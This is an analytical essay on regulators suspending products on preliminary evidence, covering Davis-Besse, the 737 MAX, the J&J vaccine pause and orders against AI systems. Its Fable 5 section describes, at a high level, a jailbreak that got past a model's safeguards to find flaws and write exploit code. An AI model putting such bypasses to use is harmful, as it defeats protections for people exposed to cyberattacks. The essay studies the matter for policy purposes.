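The usual argument for interim orders is that an authority can lift them but cannot undo permanent harm. This argument also applies to antibiotic resistance, but it fails when the suspension itself causes deaths, as in the malaria example.

Sunstein's criticism still applies to some of what the courts permit. The courts put health above economic interests, but that does not help an authority choose between two dangers to health. They also let the Commission restrict neonicotinoids without fully knowing what farmers would spray instead. A legislature could fix this by requiring every order to name the likely substitutes and assess their risks by the same standard of evidence.

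## Suspending too late and too early

European and American laws both let regulators act before they have proved a danger, but officials sometimes demand more proof than the law does. In November 2001, Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff drafted an order to close the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio by the end of the year because they suspected that part of it had cracked. They agreed to let it run for seven weeks past that deadline. Soon after it shut down in February 2002, its owner found a hole the size of a pineapple in the steel lid that helped contain the cooling water.

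### Davis-Besse: the proof staff thought they needed

The vessel that holds the nuclear fuel has a lid six inches thick. Tubes called nozzles pass through the lid, and most of them guide the control rods, which operators use to stop the reaction. In early 2001, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some nozzles. If such a crack went all the way round, the pressure inside the vessel could shoot the nozzle out and let the cooling water escape. That August, the NRC asked the owners of the 12 reactors most at risk to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown at the end of March.

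The NRC had good reason to think that Davis-Besse's nozzles had cracked. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles, and three had the more dangerous kind of crack. A common rule of thumb, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, would put the chance that Davis-Besse, the seventh reactor, also had cracked nozzles at 7 in 8. The licence allowed no leak through the vessel or its lid, and FirstEnergy would have had to shut down within 36 hours of finding one. But nobody could inspect the nozzles properly while the reactor was running.

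NRC staff believed they needed direct or absolute proof of a leak to order a shutdown, but they could get that proof only by shutting the reactor down. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by Congress's audit office, calls this a Catch-22. NRC's Inspector General had reached a similar conclusion in December 2002, in a report that the engineer Vinod Arora later circulated (Arora, 2013).

NRC's chairman, Meserve (2003), rejected this finding on behalf of the Commission. He said staff would have had to establish a leak to close the plant for breaking the no-leak rule, but they had based their draft order on a lack of reasonable assurance of safety, a ground that does not require absolute proof. He was right about the law, since NRC may act on a "potentially hazardous condition" if it has adequate evidence. The draft, *Order Modifying License*, would have taken effect immediately.

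However, the official who would have signed the order told the Inspector General that he lacked a regulatory basis for it and had never intended to issue it. Meserve replied that no senior colleague remembered the official raising such doubts. Whichever account is right, NRC had no written guidance on what staff had to show. GAO found that staff had borrowed the rules for licence amendments, which list five safety principles but do not explain what to do if a plant fails some of them. In September, staff thought Davis-Besse failed four of the five.

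### The second vote

FirstEnergy offered to shut down the reactor by February 16 and to take precautions until then, such as running it slightly cooler. On November 28, about a dozen NRC staff voted on the offer, and three of them still wanted to issue the order. According to the Inspector General, the manager in charge then held a second vote, asking whether they expected a nozzle to shoot out, or anything as serious, before February 16. Everyone agreed this was unlikely, and NRC dropped the order.

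The second vote was on the wrong question, because an accident can be unlikely and still be far too probable for a nuclear reactor. The three dissenters could consistently expect no accident and still think that FirstEnergy had not shown the plant to be safe. The cable-car operator who objected to closure at an 8% chance made the same mistake.

The deadline caused more confusion. The NRC had picked December 31 to give owners five months to find inspectors and equipment. Commissioners' assistants asked why the reactor would be safe on that date but not a few days later. Staff had no convincing answer, and nobody could have, because the risk accumulates gradually and any deadline is partly arbitrary. The argument that a few more days made little difference would also have justified repeated week-long delays from January onward.

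A better question was whether seven more weeks of electricity justified the added risk. NRC put the chance that a cracked nozzle would cause a serious loss of cooling water at 1 in 50 a year, and the chance that such a loss would damage the fuel at 1 in 370, for a combined risk of about 1 in 18,500 a year. For the seven weeks, NRC arrived at 1 in 200,000, although its yearly figure implies about 1 in 140,000. GAO found that even a risk of 1 in 200,000 was ten times what NRC's guidance suggested accepting when a plant wanted its technical specifications relaxed. NRC officials answered that the situation was temporary and that they had allowed much higher risks at other plants.

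Under the threshold formula, the decision depended heavily on this estimate. Judging by what FirstEnergy paid for replacement power during an ordinary refuelling, replacement power for seven weeks would have cost about $27 million. If the chance of damage to the fuel was 1 in 200,000, closing the plant made sense only if the accident would cause more than $5 trillion of harm. NRC later calculated that the hole, together with faults in the pumps and the water recirculation system, had created a 6 in 1,000 chance of such damage in the year before the discovery. If that risk was spread evenly over the year, the chance for seven weeks was about 1 in 1,240, and the necessary harm falls to about $33 billion. A large release of radiation could cost more than that, but an accident confined to the concrete containment building would probably cost less.

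So even the later estimate does not settle the matter. As with the five plants that the NRC closed in 1979, the better argument for an order was that the company could no longer show it met the terms of its licence.

NRC also relied on promises it had not checked. Staff thought the most useful precaution was an operator whose only job was to start the emergency cooling. After approving the delay, they learned that FirstEnergy planned to give the task to someone with other duties. Meserve called this a misunderstanding that staff quickly resolved and said it did not affect their risk assessment. He accepted, however, that they should have recorded their reasons sooner. NRC took a year to send FirstEnergy a written explanation. In 2006 the company admitted that employees had knowingly given NRC false information to get the delay, and agreed to pay $28 million.

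### Judging the decision by the hole

Meserve accused the Inspector General of "Monday-morning quarterbacking". Staff had debated cracks, which they had predicted well. The inspection found 24 in five of the 69 nozzles. Only one ran around a nozzle, and it did not go all the way through the wall. The hole had a different cause. Boric acid, which operators dissolve in the cooling water to help control the reaction, had leaked through the cracks and eaten away the steel for at least four years.

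He was right that the hole does not prove staff misjudged the cracks, though seven weeks without an accident do not prove they judged well either. When FirstEnergy found the hole, only a lining less than a third of an inch thick was holding the water in, and NRC later estimated that it would have lasted another 2 to 13 months. Some of GAO's criticisms would hold even without the hole. NRC's risk estimate exceeded its own limits, staff had not calculated how uncertain the estimate was, and they had kept no record of how the plant came to satisfy the safety principles it had failed in September. NRC (2004) complained that GAO's account of its actions was unbalanced, and maintained that it already had enough guidance for shutdown decisions.

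Signs of the corrosion had been visible for years. From late 1998 to May 2001, workers had to clean boric acid out of the building's air coolers 28 times, which they had seldom done before. Filters clogged with acid and rust. A FirstEnergy official said that in 2000 he had shown an NRC inspector a report with photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid. The inspector did not remember the report, but said he would not have thought the condition significant.

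Unexplained leakage of cooling water had also risen, from about 0.06 gallons a minute to between 0.15 and 0.25. The NRC did not pursue it because it was well below the licence limit of one gallon a minute. The leak that made the hole was probably only 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the limit. Fixed limits let a regulator close a reactor without having to argue the case, but at Davis-Besse the limit gave officials a reason not to investigate leakage below it.

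Hindsight makes these clues look more obvious than they were. A plant produces thousands of reports a year, and a faulty valve had explained much of the leakage in 1999. A fairer test is whether someone who knew the subject would have recognised the pattern at the time, and GAO's consultants thought they would have. French plants had found this kind of corrosion in the previous decade, and a 1987 industry study had concluded that it could remove up to four inches of steel a year. The regional inspector who oversaw the 2000 refuelling did not know about NRC's own letters to plants on boric acid. NRC also considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected Davis-Besse less. The plant stayed shut for two years, which cost the company about $640 million.

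### The 737 MAX: an unsafe condition and a forecast

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground aircraft with an airworthiness directive, an order owners must obey before flying. Under section 39.5 of its regulations, it issues one when it finds that an unsafe condition exists in an aircraft and is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. The rule does not define "unsafe condition" or name a standard of proof. A separate statute lets the head of the agency issue emergency orders immediately if, in their opinion, an emergency affects air safety.

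On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed it down. On November 7 the FAA issued a directive reminding pilots how to regain control. The agency had therefore found an unsafe condition in the whole fleet within two weeks of the crash. The remaining question was whether instructions to pilots were enough while Boeing rewrote the software, and section 39.5 gives no test for that.

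According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, FAA engineers calculated that, without a software fix, there could be more than 15 fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over the 30-year life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. FlightGlobal dates this forecast to December 3. The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft fly in the meantime.

The committee describes the forecast as one fatal crash every two years. That is correct for a fleet of 4,800, but only about 240 aircraft were flying at the time of the first crash. If the crashes are spread evenly, the forecast implies one for every 9,600 aircraft-years (one aircraft in service for one year). Between December and July, the growing fleet would have flown roughly 250 aircraft-years. The forecast therefore implied about a 1 in 40 chance of a crash before the fix, which equals an expected toll of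 five deaths. An official who trusted these figures could reasonably have hesitated to ground hundreds of airliners for seven months.

The figures did not justify that trust. They were based on the assumption that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly if MCAS malfunctioned. The forecast rises in proportion to this number, so if ten in 100 failed, the chance of a crash before July would be about 1 in 4. The failure rate in the few known cases was much higher. The aircraft that crashed had suffered the same malfunction the day before, and only one of the two crews known to have faced it had recovered.

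A rough check would also have raised doubts. At the forecast rate, a fleet of 240 planes would have about one crash in 40 years, but a MAX had just crashed 17 months after the model entered service. One crash could be bad luck, and pilots now had the directive. Even so, the comparison shows how much the FAA was relying on the directive to work.

Boeing had better evidence from a 2012 simulator test, in which one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. The House Transportation Committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA about the test, so it would be unfair to judge the agency as if it had known. However, before relying on the 99% figure, the FAA could have tested a few dozen ordinary airline pilots in a simulator, which would have taken days or weeks.

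In February 2019, an internal FAA review of MCAS found no breach of the agency's rules by Boeing. That was weak evidence of safety, because a design can comply with every rule and still be dangerous if the rules overlook the danger. In 2022, a National Academies review recommended broad improvements to how the FAA analyses risk. A critic quoted in The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* said the FAA had refused to talk to the reviewers about the data behind its MAX forecast.

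### Three days in March 2019

On March 10, 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people. China, Britain, France, Germany, Australia and other countries had grounded the aircraft by March 12. That evening the FAA said its review had found "no basis to order grounding the aircraft" and that no other country had supplied data that would justify doing so.

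The next morning, Boeing showed FAA officials the flight paths of the two aircraft on one screen, and the paths were similar. Investigators had also found a wing part in the wreckage showing that the flaps had been up, and MCAS works only when they are. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, told the House Transportation Committee that he then walked to the acting administrator's office and said, "we need to ground the fleet". The FAA issued the order that afternoon, saying only that the similarities warranted investigating whether there was a common cause.

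The FAA was wrong to think it had no useful data before then, because the second crash was itself evidence. Suppose that on March 9 officials saw a 10% chance that the directive had failed to control the danger, and that a crash in the months since the directive had a 2% chance if the directive was working and a 40% chance if it was not. The likelihood ratio is 20, so the crash alone would have raised the probability of failure from 10% to 69%. These numbers are invented, but a second crash soon after take-off, within five months and in a new model, would raise the probability under almost any plausible numbers.

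The other regulators knew no more than the FAA did, but they grounded the plane without waiting for the flight data. They turned out to be right, which doesn't prove that they reasoned well. If a bomb had caused the second crash, the same groundings might now look like panic. But the FAA could have lifted a grounding within days if the flight paths had not matched.

No MAX crashed between March 10 and 13, but the chance of a third crash in those three days was roughly 2%. With 387 aircraft in service, the period amounted to about three aircraft-years of flying, and the MAX had crashed about once every 150 aircraft-years. The December forecast had implied only slightly more risk over seven months. The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States.

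### The MD-11 in November 2025

The FAA moved sooner after the next crash of this kind. On November 4, 2025, the left engine and the structure that held it broke away from a UPS MD-11 cargo plane as it took off from Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed the crew of three and more than ten people on the ground. Four days later, while investigators were still looking for the cause, the FAA prohibited MD-11 flights until operators had inspected the aircraft and made any repairs by a method it approved. Within a week it extended the order to the related DC-10.

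The FAA based the directive on the test in section 39.5. It found that the condition was likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design, although it did not yet know why the engine had come off. That is a sensible reading of "likely" for a regulator that must act within days.

The MD-11 order is weak evidence that the agency had learned from the MAX, because the decision was easier. The videos made clear what had failed, and the MD-11 is an old freighter with a small fleet. UPS and FedEx had already stopped flying theirs on Boeing's recommendation, so the order cost them little at first.

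Investigators found fatigue cracks where the engine structure joined the wing. In a 2011 letter, Boeing had already told operators about failures of a bearing part at the same joint, but had concluded that they would not endanger a flight. The letter looks damning in hindsight, but manufacturers send many such letters about worn parts, and most never lead to an accident. Even so, repeated failures of a part that helps hold an engine on deserved further review.

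### The Johnson & Johnson pause

On April 13, 2021, FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's covid vaccine. Six women aged 18 to 48 had developed a rare kind of blood clot in the brain and a low count of platelets, which help blood clot, and one of the women had died. Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses, or about 0.9 reported cases per million doses.

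With only six cases, the true rate could by chance have been between about a third of the observed rate and twice it, and doctors might have missed other cases. The agencies also knew that European regulators had linked AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses similar technology, to the same unusual combination of symptoms, which made a coincidence much less likely. Doctors also needed a warning because heparin, the usual treatment for clots, might make this condition worse.

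The pause lasted ten days. By its end, the count had risen to 15 cases and three deaths in about 8 million doses. All 15 patients were women, and 13 were under 50. For every million doses given to women under 50, CDC expected seven clotting cases and estimated that the vaccine would prevent six covid deaths and 297 hospital stays. For women 50 and over, it expected about one clotting case and estimated that the vaccine would prevent hundreds of deaths. CDC's advisers voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccination for all adults, with a warning.

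The clots occurred in about two cases per million doses, so the pause would have prevented only a couple even if it had delayed a million vaccinations. Its main benefit was that officials found more cases, learned who was at risk and told doctors what to look for. The threshold formula leaves out the value of this information, so it undervalues a short pause that will probably produce better evidence.

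The harm from the pause is harder to measure. In YouGov's surveys, the share of Americans who considered the Johnson & Johnson vaccine safe fell from 52% before the pause to 37% just after it, while confidence in the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines hardly changed. Daily doses of all COVID-19 vaccines peaked at about 3.4 million around the day the pause began, then fell steeply. Critics blamed the pause, but it is unclear from the timing alone how much of the fall it caused. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine made up less than 5% of the doses given by then, and the people keenest to be vaccinated had already had their shots.

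The agencies could have paused the vaccine only for women under 50. The first six cases were all in that group, and older people were at far greater risk from covid. Six cases were too few to show that the vaccine was safe for everyone else, but its danger to a 70-year-old would have had to be many times greater to outweigh its protection.

The danger was real, so the vaccine's return does not make the pause a false alarm. By March 2022 the United States had recorded 60 cases and nine deaths, and that May the FDA restricted the vaccine mainly to adults who could not or would not take another one. By then other vaccines were plentiful and people lost much less by giving this one up, so the restriction does not prove that resuming in April 2021 was a mistake.

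### Warning signs

This checklist is biased because it is drawn from failures. Many plants probably leak a little below the limit without a hole in the lid, and nobody investigates them. None of these signs therefore justifies a suspension, but each is a reason for officials to stop and answer the question in the last column.

| Warning sign | Where it appeared | Question to answer |
|---|---|---|
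| Officials demand proof of damage | Davis-Besse | Has the company shown that the product is safe enough to meet the terms of its approval? |
| Only a shutdown could produce the missing evidence | Davis-Besse | What does the record of similar products suggest? |
| Staff vote on whether they expect an accident | Davis-Besse | Is the chance of an accident low enough? |
| The argument is about why one date is safer than the next | Davis-Besse | Is the extra time worth the extra risk? |
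| Officials treat a reading below the limit, or compliance with the rules, as proof of safety | Davis-Besse, 737 MAX | Was the rule written with this danger in mind? |
| People keep dealing with the same symptom | Davis-Besse, MD-11 | What else could be causing it? |
| The estimate depends on one untested assumption | 737 MAX | How does the answer change if the assumption is wrong by a factor of ten? |
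| Safety depends on someone reacting correctly | Davis-Besse, 737 MAX | Has anyone tested whether ordinary staff can do it? |
| Officials say they have no data after a second, similar accident | 737 MAX | How surprising would that accident be if the product were safe? |
| One order covers groups with very different risks | Johnson & Johnson | Would a narrower order protect nearly as many people? |
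| Officials count the injuries but not the lost benefits or public trust | A risk in the Johnson & Johnson pause | What will people do instead, and will they come back? |

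## AI systems already ordered out of use

Governments have also taken AI systems out of use on preliminary evidence. The US Commerce Department did so in June 2026, California in October 2023, and Italy's data-protection authority in March 2023 and January 2025. Only California acted under rules written for the kind of system it was stopping.

| Order | Legal power | What the authority had to find | How long it lasted |
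|---|---|---|---|
| US against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export controls | An unacceptable risk of use by foreign military intelligence | 18 days |
| California against Cruise's driverless taxis | Rules for autonomous vehicles | An unreasonable risk to the public, among other grounds | Still in force when General Motors gave up the business 14 months later |
| Italy against ChatGPT | Data-protection law | Breaches of that law, on a preliminary view | About four weeks |
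| Italy against DeepSeek | Data-protection law | The same | No end date |

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying AI model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. It offered Fable 5 to the public with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a technique for getting round such safeguards.

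Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak for Fable within days. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic about it. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive described the problem to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next afternoon, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. Anthropic did not, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Both models were offline everywhere by about 10 p.m.

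On paper, Lutnick's order was narrower. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Lutnick seems to have intended this. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites a US official who said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called Lutnick after reading the letter, and that Lutnick confirmed the goal was to take the models offline.

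### An export power with a vague trigger

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for certain exports from then on. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the department had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The department published neither this letter nor its reasons, so lawyers at first had to guess at the legal basis.

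Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions Lutnick cited. One is a regulation on exports that might serve military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, and its test is whether that risk is "unacceptable". The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), reports that Commerce had never used its powers over emerging technology in this way before.

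Neither provision sets a standard of proof, a minimum probability of harm, or a period over which to measure that probability. Commerce did not have to weigh what users would lose. The Act also exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its rules on court review. A judge therefore could not have applied even the lenient arbitrary-and-capricious test, although Anthropic could still have argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

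Anthropic would have had a respectable argument that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But people who use Fable send questions and receive answers, while the model stays on Anthropic's servers. Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

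Commerce had two possible replies. The first was that access may eventually give away some of the technology, because users can train a rival model on a large number of Fable's answers. The second was that some answers might themselves count as controlled technology, for instance if they explained how to build a cyberattack. Rozenshtein points out that the second argument would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's safeguards failed to block those answers, so the legal dispute depended partly on what the jailbreak could do.

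### What the jailbreak could do

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said the technique got past the guardrails separating Fable from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos, and that a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was serious by any definition. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that officials also said five other companies had found a way past the guardrails.

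Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government gave the company only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted mainly of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic had seen a demonstration that turned up a few minor flaws, all already known.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published after two weeks of talks, acknowledges that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But Anthropic had by then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who thought the researchers had asked only what people defending a system would normally ask.

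Amazon's finding was good evidence that one of Fable's safeguards had failed, but much weaker evidence that attackers could now do something new. Suppose a jailbreak that opened all of Mythos's abilities would produce results like Amazon's 95% of the time, and one that opened only routine abilities would do so 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio would then be about 1.2, so the results would barely distinguish the two. A better test would have used the technique on attacks that Mythos can carry out and GPT-5.5 cannot. Even a few successes would have strongly supported the government.

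The government may have had such results. The US official who spoke to Axios said the government had run its own tests, but neither the official's account nor Anthropic's describes what those tests had found at the time of the order.

Anthropic also argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no company could release a new one, since testers can find some way round every safeguard in use. An administration official answered in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that other models were not national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. That answer is good in principle, because under the threshold formula a small chance that a safeguard will fail matters more when the abilities it guards are more dangerous. But it works only if the jailbreak reached those more dangerous abilities, which Anthropic denied.

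The ban was also far broader than the danger named in the letter. That danger was use by the military intelligence services of a few countries, but the ban covered citizens of every US ally. Nearly 80 security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the ban, arguing that it had taken the best models away from defenders for no good reason. The government could have replied that a narrower ban would have been easy to evade, because Anthropic could not tell a Chinese intelligence officer from a French student.

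### Ninety minutes to respond

The two sides disagree about what happened on June 12. Officials told Axios that they had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A senior White House official told Politico that the export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted in Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Sacks said Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak or take Fable down.

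People close to Anthropic say the government first called at 1 p.m. and gave a 90-minute deadline but no details. They say executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything. Most of these claims come from unnamed people with an interest in the dispute. Still, the accounts agree that officials asked for a shutdown and that Anthropic argued about how serious the problem was instead of pausing access while they looked into it.

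On the jailbreak, Anthropic had something close to the advance notice and chance to reply that most of the justices favoured in *Brock v. Roadway Express*, because Amazon had already told it about the problem and it put its case to officials that day. It apparently had no chance to respond to another possible reason for the order. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said officials never mentioned this when they discussed the jailbreak.

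The case for such a short deadline depends on how new the danger was. The government had known about the jailbreak for only a day, but Anthropic says the government had helped to test Fable before its release and had approved it. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had wanted emergency export controls before the release, after losing trust in Anthropic over which organisations it allowed to use Mythos. If so, officials had time to prepare their evidence and give the company a proper chance to answer it.

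Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The administration said the export order was unrelated to this dispute, but Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that events showed he had been right to expel the company, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). His remark doesn't prove that Lutnick acted out of hostility, but the reasons for the order were unpublished, so outsiders had little other evidence of his motive.

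Anthropic could apply for a licence, and its engineers met officials almost daily, but nobody offered it a hearing before an independent judge. On June 18, four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) to ask when officials had first raised their concerns, what tests the officials had relied on, whether weaker models had the same abilities, and what "evidentiary thresholds" Commerce had applied.

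The only known court challenge came from a customer, the legal software company Legion LegalTech. It asked a federal judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, reports that the case ended in dismissal once access returned. It therefore remains unsettled whether using a model remotely counts as an export.

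### How the order ended

For the first two weeks it was unclear what Anthropic had to prove. On June 12 an official said that the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The next day Sacks said the order should end once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. Other officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible. Of these three conditions, Anthropic had control only over patching the jailbreak. The owner of the Peach Bottom reactor was also unsure what it had to prove after the 1987 shutdown, but it knew that the dispute was about its managers.

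Commerce loosened the order in stages. On June 26 it let more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 was the version with fewer safeguards, but the danger depended on who was using the model, and Commerce had approved these users by name.

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The company says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. According to the US official, the NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged the company's first changes inadequate and made it do more. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both statements can be true, because CAISI could have considered the safeguards strong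 overall and still wanted a known weakness fixed.

Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, and both models returned the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), his letter refers to Anthropic's commitments to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

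These commitments go well beyond fixing the jailbreak. That makes some sense, since patching one jailbreak does not prevent the next. But a company that is losing its main products under an open-ended order, with almost no prospect of court review, will agree to a great deal even if the evidence against it is weak. A time limit or an early hearing would have given Anthropic a real alternative to settling.

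Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily people could find it. The first two scores measure severity, and the others relate to how likely the harm is and how soon it might come. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would have scored low on the first score. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a scale that produces this result, but a regulator could use the same four scores against the company. The scale would not settle how convincing the evidence for each score must be.

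### Cruise's driverless taxis

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked, hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, effective immediately. Under the state's rules for autonomous vehicles, the department may suspend a testing permit if the company's conduct makes its tests an unreasonable risk to the public. It may suspend a permit for public service if the cars are unsafe or the company has misrepresented safety information. It must act immediately if road safety requires it. The rules do not quantify unreasonable risk or specify a standard of proof.

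The department relied on the crash and on what it said Cruise had concealed. According to the department, the video Cruise showed officials the day after the crash ended when the car first stopped, before the dragging. The department said it learned about the dragging from another agency and did not receive the full video until October 13. Cruise said it had played the whole video at the first meeting.

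Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, later concluded that both sides were partly right. Cruise's staff had tried to play the full video, but a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the dragging clearly. Employees who knew about the dragging had decided to rely on the video and never mentioned the dragging themselves. In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging.

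One crash is weak evidence of how often a fleet will have accidents, and Cruise's cars had driven millions of miles, but this crash revealed a fault that other cars probably shared. Engineers hired by Cruise found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, which made the car pull over when it should have stayed where it was. Any other Cruise taxi that misclassified a collision in the same way would also have started moving again. The concealment made matters worse because the department relied on the company's own reports to judge the cars' safety.

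The suspension could have been broader, but it let Cruise keep testing its cars with a human driver ready to take over. In August, after one of the taxis collided with a fire engine, the department had tried an even milder measure, having Cruise halve its fleet. The department also had the full video of the dragging for 11 days before it issued the suspension, which was long enough to ask Cruise about it.

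Cruise could contest the suspension only after it had taken effect. The department set no end date and told the company what it had to do to reapply for its permits. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless service in the rest of the country, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded to a collision. The update could not restore officials' trust in Cruise's reports, and Cruise had still not regained its permits when General Motors stopped funding its taxis in December 2024.

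### ChatGPT and DeepSeek in Italy

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, acted against OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT on March 30, 2023. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the Garante can temporarily stop a company from processing personal data without showing that anyone is likely to be injured.

The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and appeared to have no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models. It also said that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people and that OpenAI did not check users' ages. Ten days earlier, a fault had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. Most of this evidence was easy to obtain. For example, anyone could see that the sign-up page had no age check.

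The order took effect at once, without a hearing, and gave OpenAI 20 days to report what it had done in response. OpenAI said it believed it complied with privacy law, but it blocked ChatGPT in Italy. As with Fable, the authority had banned less than the whole service, and the company shut the service down because it could not otherwise comply. But OpenAI could tell roughly where its users were, so people outside Italy kept access.

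On April 11 the Garante listed what OpenAI had to do for the order to be lifted, and set April 30 as the deadline for most of it. OpenAI had to publish a clearer privacy notice, ask users to confirm their age, and let people object to the use of their data for training. ChatGPT was available again in Italy on April 28. The Garante continued to investigate whether the training had been lawful, but OpenAI knew within two weeks of the order what would end it. Anthropic never had such a list, though its problem was also harder to translate into specific requirements.

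Before acting against the Chinese company DeepSeek, the Garante asked it on January 28, 2025, what personal data its chatbot collected and whether the company stored that data in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called the answer completely insufficient and on January 30 ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores. Anyone could still download DeepSeek's models and run them on their own computers, which an order against the company could not prevent.

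### What a safety statute would have required

When Lutnick acted, Congress had not passed a safety statute for models like Fable, though bills were introduced later. Such a law could have let regulators suspend an AI system on adequate evidence of a substantial likelihood of serious harm within the next few months.

California could probably have met this test against Cruise, given a badly injured victim, a video, and hundreds of cars running similar software on public streets. Whether the case against Fable would meet it depends on the results of the government's unpublished tests. If the jailbreak gave attackers Mythos's full hacking abilities, a regulator would not have needed to wait for an attack, just as EPA did not need to find a child harmed by DCPA. If it gave them only what GPT-5.5 already offered, suspending Fable would have prevented almost no harm, because attackers could have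 used GPT-5.5 instead.

A law could also copy the clinical hold and make too little information to judge the risk a ground for suspension. That ground would have fit Fable's case for the few days needed to test the jailbreak properly. The suspension would need a short time limit, because testers will keep finding new jailbreaks and a regulator could otherwise keep any model on hold indefinitely. The same ground fits DeepSeek's refusal to answer questions, if the missing information concerned safety.

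The case against ChatGPT would have been the weakest, because using personal data unlawfully can wrong millions of people without putting any of them in imminent danger. The missing age check was the closest thing to a safety problem. The Garante had relied partly on a similar gap in February 2023, when it acted against Replika, a virtual companion chatbot, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people.

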